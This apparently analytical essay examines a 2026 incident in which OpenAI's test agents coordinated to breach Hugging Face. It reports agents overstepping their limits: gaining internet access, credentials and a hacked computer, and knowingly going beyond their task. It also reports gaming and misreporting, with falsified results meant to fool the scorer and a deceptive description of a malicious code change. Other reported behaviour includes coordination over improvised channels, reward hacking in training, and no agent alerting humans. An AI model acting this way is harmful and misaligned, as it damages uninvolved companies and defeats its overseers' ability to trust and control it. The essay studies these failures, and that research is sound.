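The agents' affordances, or means of action, grew during the incident. Each agent started in its own environment, with access to a shared service for installing software. The agents ended up with internet access, a hacked third-party computer, other people's credentials and help from hundreds of other agents. Bengio's proposal treats affordances as something a developer can withhold. Withholding them is still sensible, but a list of an agent's permissions only describes what it starts with, and a skilled agent may be able to gain more.

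Ngo warned that a group can be a goal-directed agent even if its members are not, but neither Carlsmith nor Bengio lists coordination as a separate item. There is strong evidence that the agents in this attack coordinated. They assigned owners to projects, vetoed one another's plans, and asked others to leave shared resources alone. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Coordination sometimes failed, as when an agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and then went ahead. Still, Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone.

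The hardest question is whether the agents had goals beyond the task. Many helped others without any clear benefit to themselves. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run so that the group could learn about the scorer, reasoning that its own chances were already poor: "Sacrifice rational." Its task didn't require it to help other agents pass. But OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and found that training had also reinforced the use of improvised channels in rare cases. The agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. The reports suggest a learned tendency to help other agents, but they don't establish whether any agent had a goal that would have lasted beyond the test.

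### The agents knew they were exceeding their task

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and saw no case where an agent concluded that it was allowed. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and decided to continue. In July, before the detailed reports, Fortune (2026) had said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task.

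A few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. In terms of Carlsmith's 2025 framework, the agents had some inhibitions, but these were rarely strong enough to outweigh the prospect of passing. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

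At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained results that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small tests of the technique, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer. Attempts to deceive people were rarer. In one of the clearest, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The transcripts are therefore weaker evidence of scheming against humans than the number of falsified ones might suggest, though the investigators warn that more sophisticated falsification would have been harder to detect.

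### How common is such behaviour?

Although 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack, most didn't. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% joined the main message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. A rough comparison comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which in August 2026 reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) during its own cyber testing. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 5% and 14%.

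These percentages don't measure quite the same thing, since an unsanctioned action may be much less serious than breaking into a company. They also come from cyber tests, where an agent's job is to attack software, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents would misbehave in ordinary office work. But they make it harder to dismiss the July attack as something only OpenAI's test could have produced. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

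A low rate per agent also offers little protection when many agents run at once, because one agent can set up a message board and draw in others. In July, 533 agents were already established on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined the attack.

### Partial arrival or a narrow task with too much access?

Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and helped investigate the incident, gave her personal view in Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. There is a good case that dangerous agency has arrived in part. Real systems combined skill, planning, persistence and coordination, expanded their own means of action, and knowingly went beyond their instructions, all without any apparent ambition to rule anyone.

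A less alarming interpretation is that the agents were pursuing a narrow task with too much access. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and influence from other agents. OpenAI was also slow to respond. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its coding product could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate.

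The less alarming interpretation better explains the agents' aims, because so much of their work was about the scorer, but it is less convincing about how they gained access. OpenAI left openings, but the agents did most of the work of turning them into access to Hugging Face. Calling the incident an outlier also understates the role of training. OpenAI's review found that some agents had earned rewards for exploiting their surroundings in unintended ways, and that this behaviour became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the main model. And even if the agents had only the narrow goal of passing a test, they attacked a company that had no part in it.

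The two interpretations differ on what the agents would do after they succeeded. Nobody found out in July, because most of the important agents stopped before they had a passing result they trusted. Researchers could recreate the test inside a simulated internet, let the agents pass, tell them they had passed, and leave them running with the access they had gained. The narrow-task interpretation would look more likely if the agents stopped collecting credentials, but if they kept expanding their access or tried to hide it from staff, they would seem to want power for something other than the test.

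Researchers could also give agents the same openings but only solvable tasks. OpenAI's figures suggest that far fewer would look for a way out. If many still did, impossible tasks would be a poor explanation for the search. Researchers could test whether the agents' willingness to help one another came from training by comparing two otherwise similar models, only one of which had been trained to work in groups.

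A full outside investigation of what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July might answer some of these questions without new experiments. METR wants independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, inquiries into the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives. But even the investigators who came in August couldn't query the internal model that drove the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI's own researchers had lost access too.
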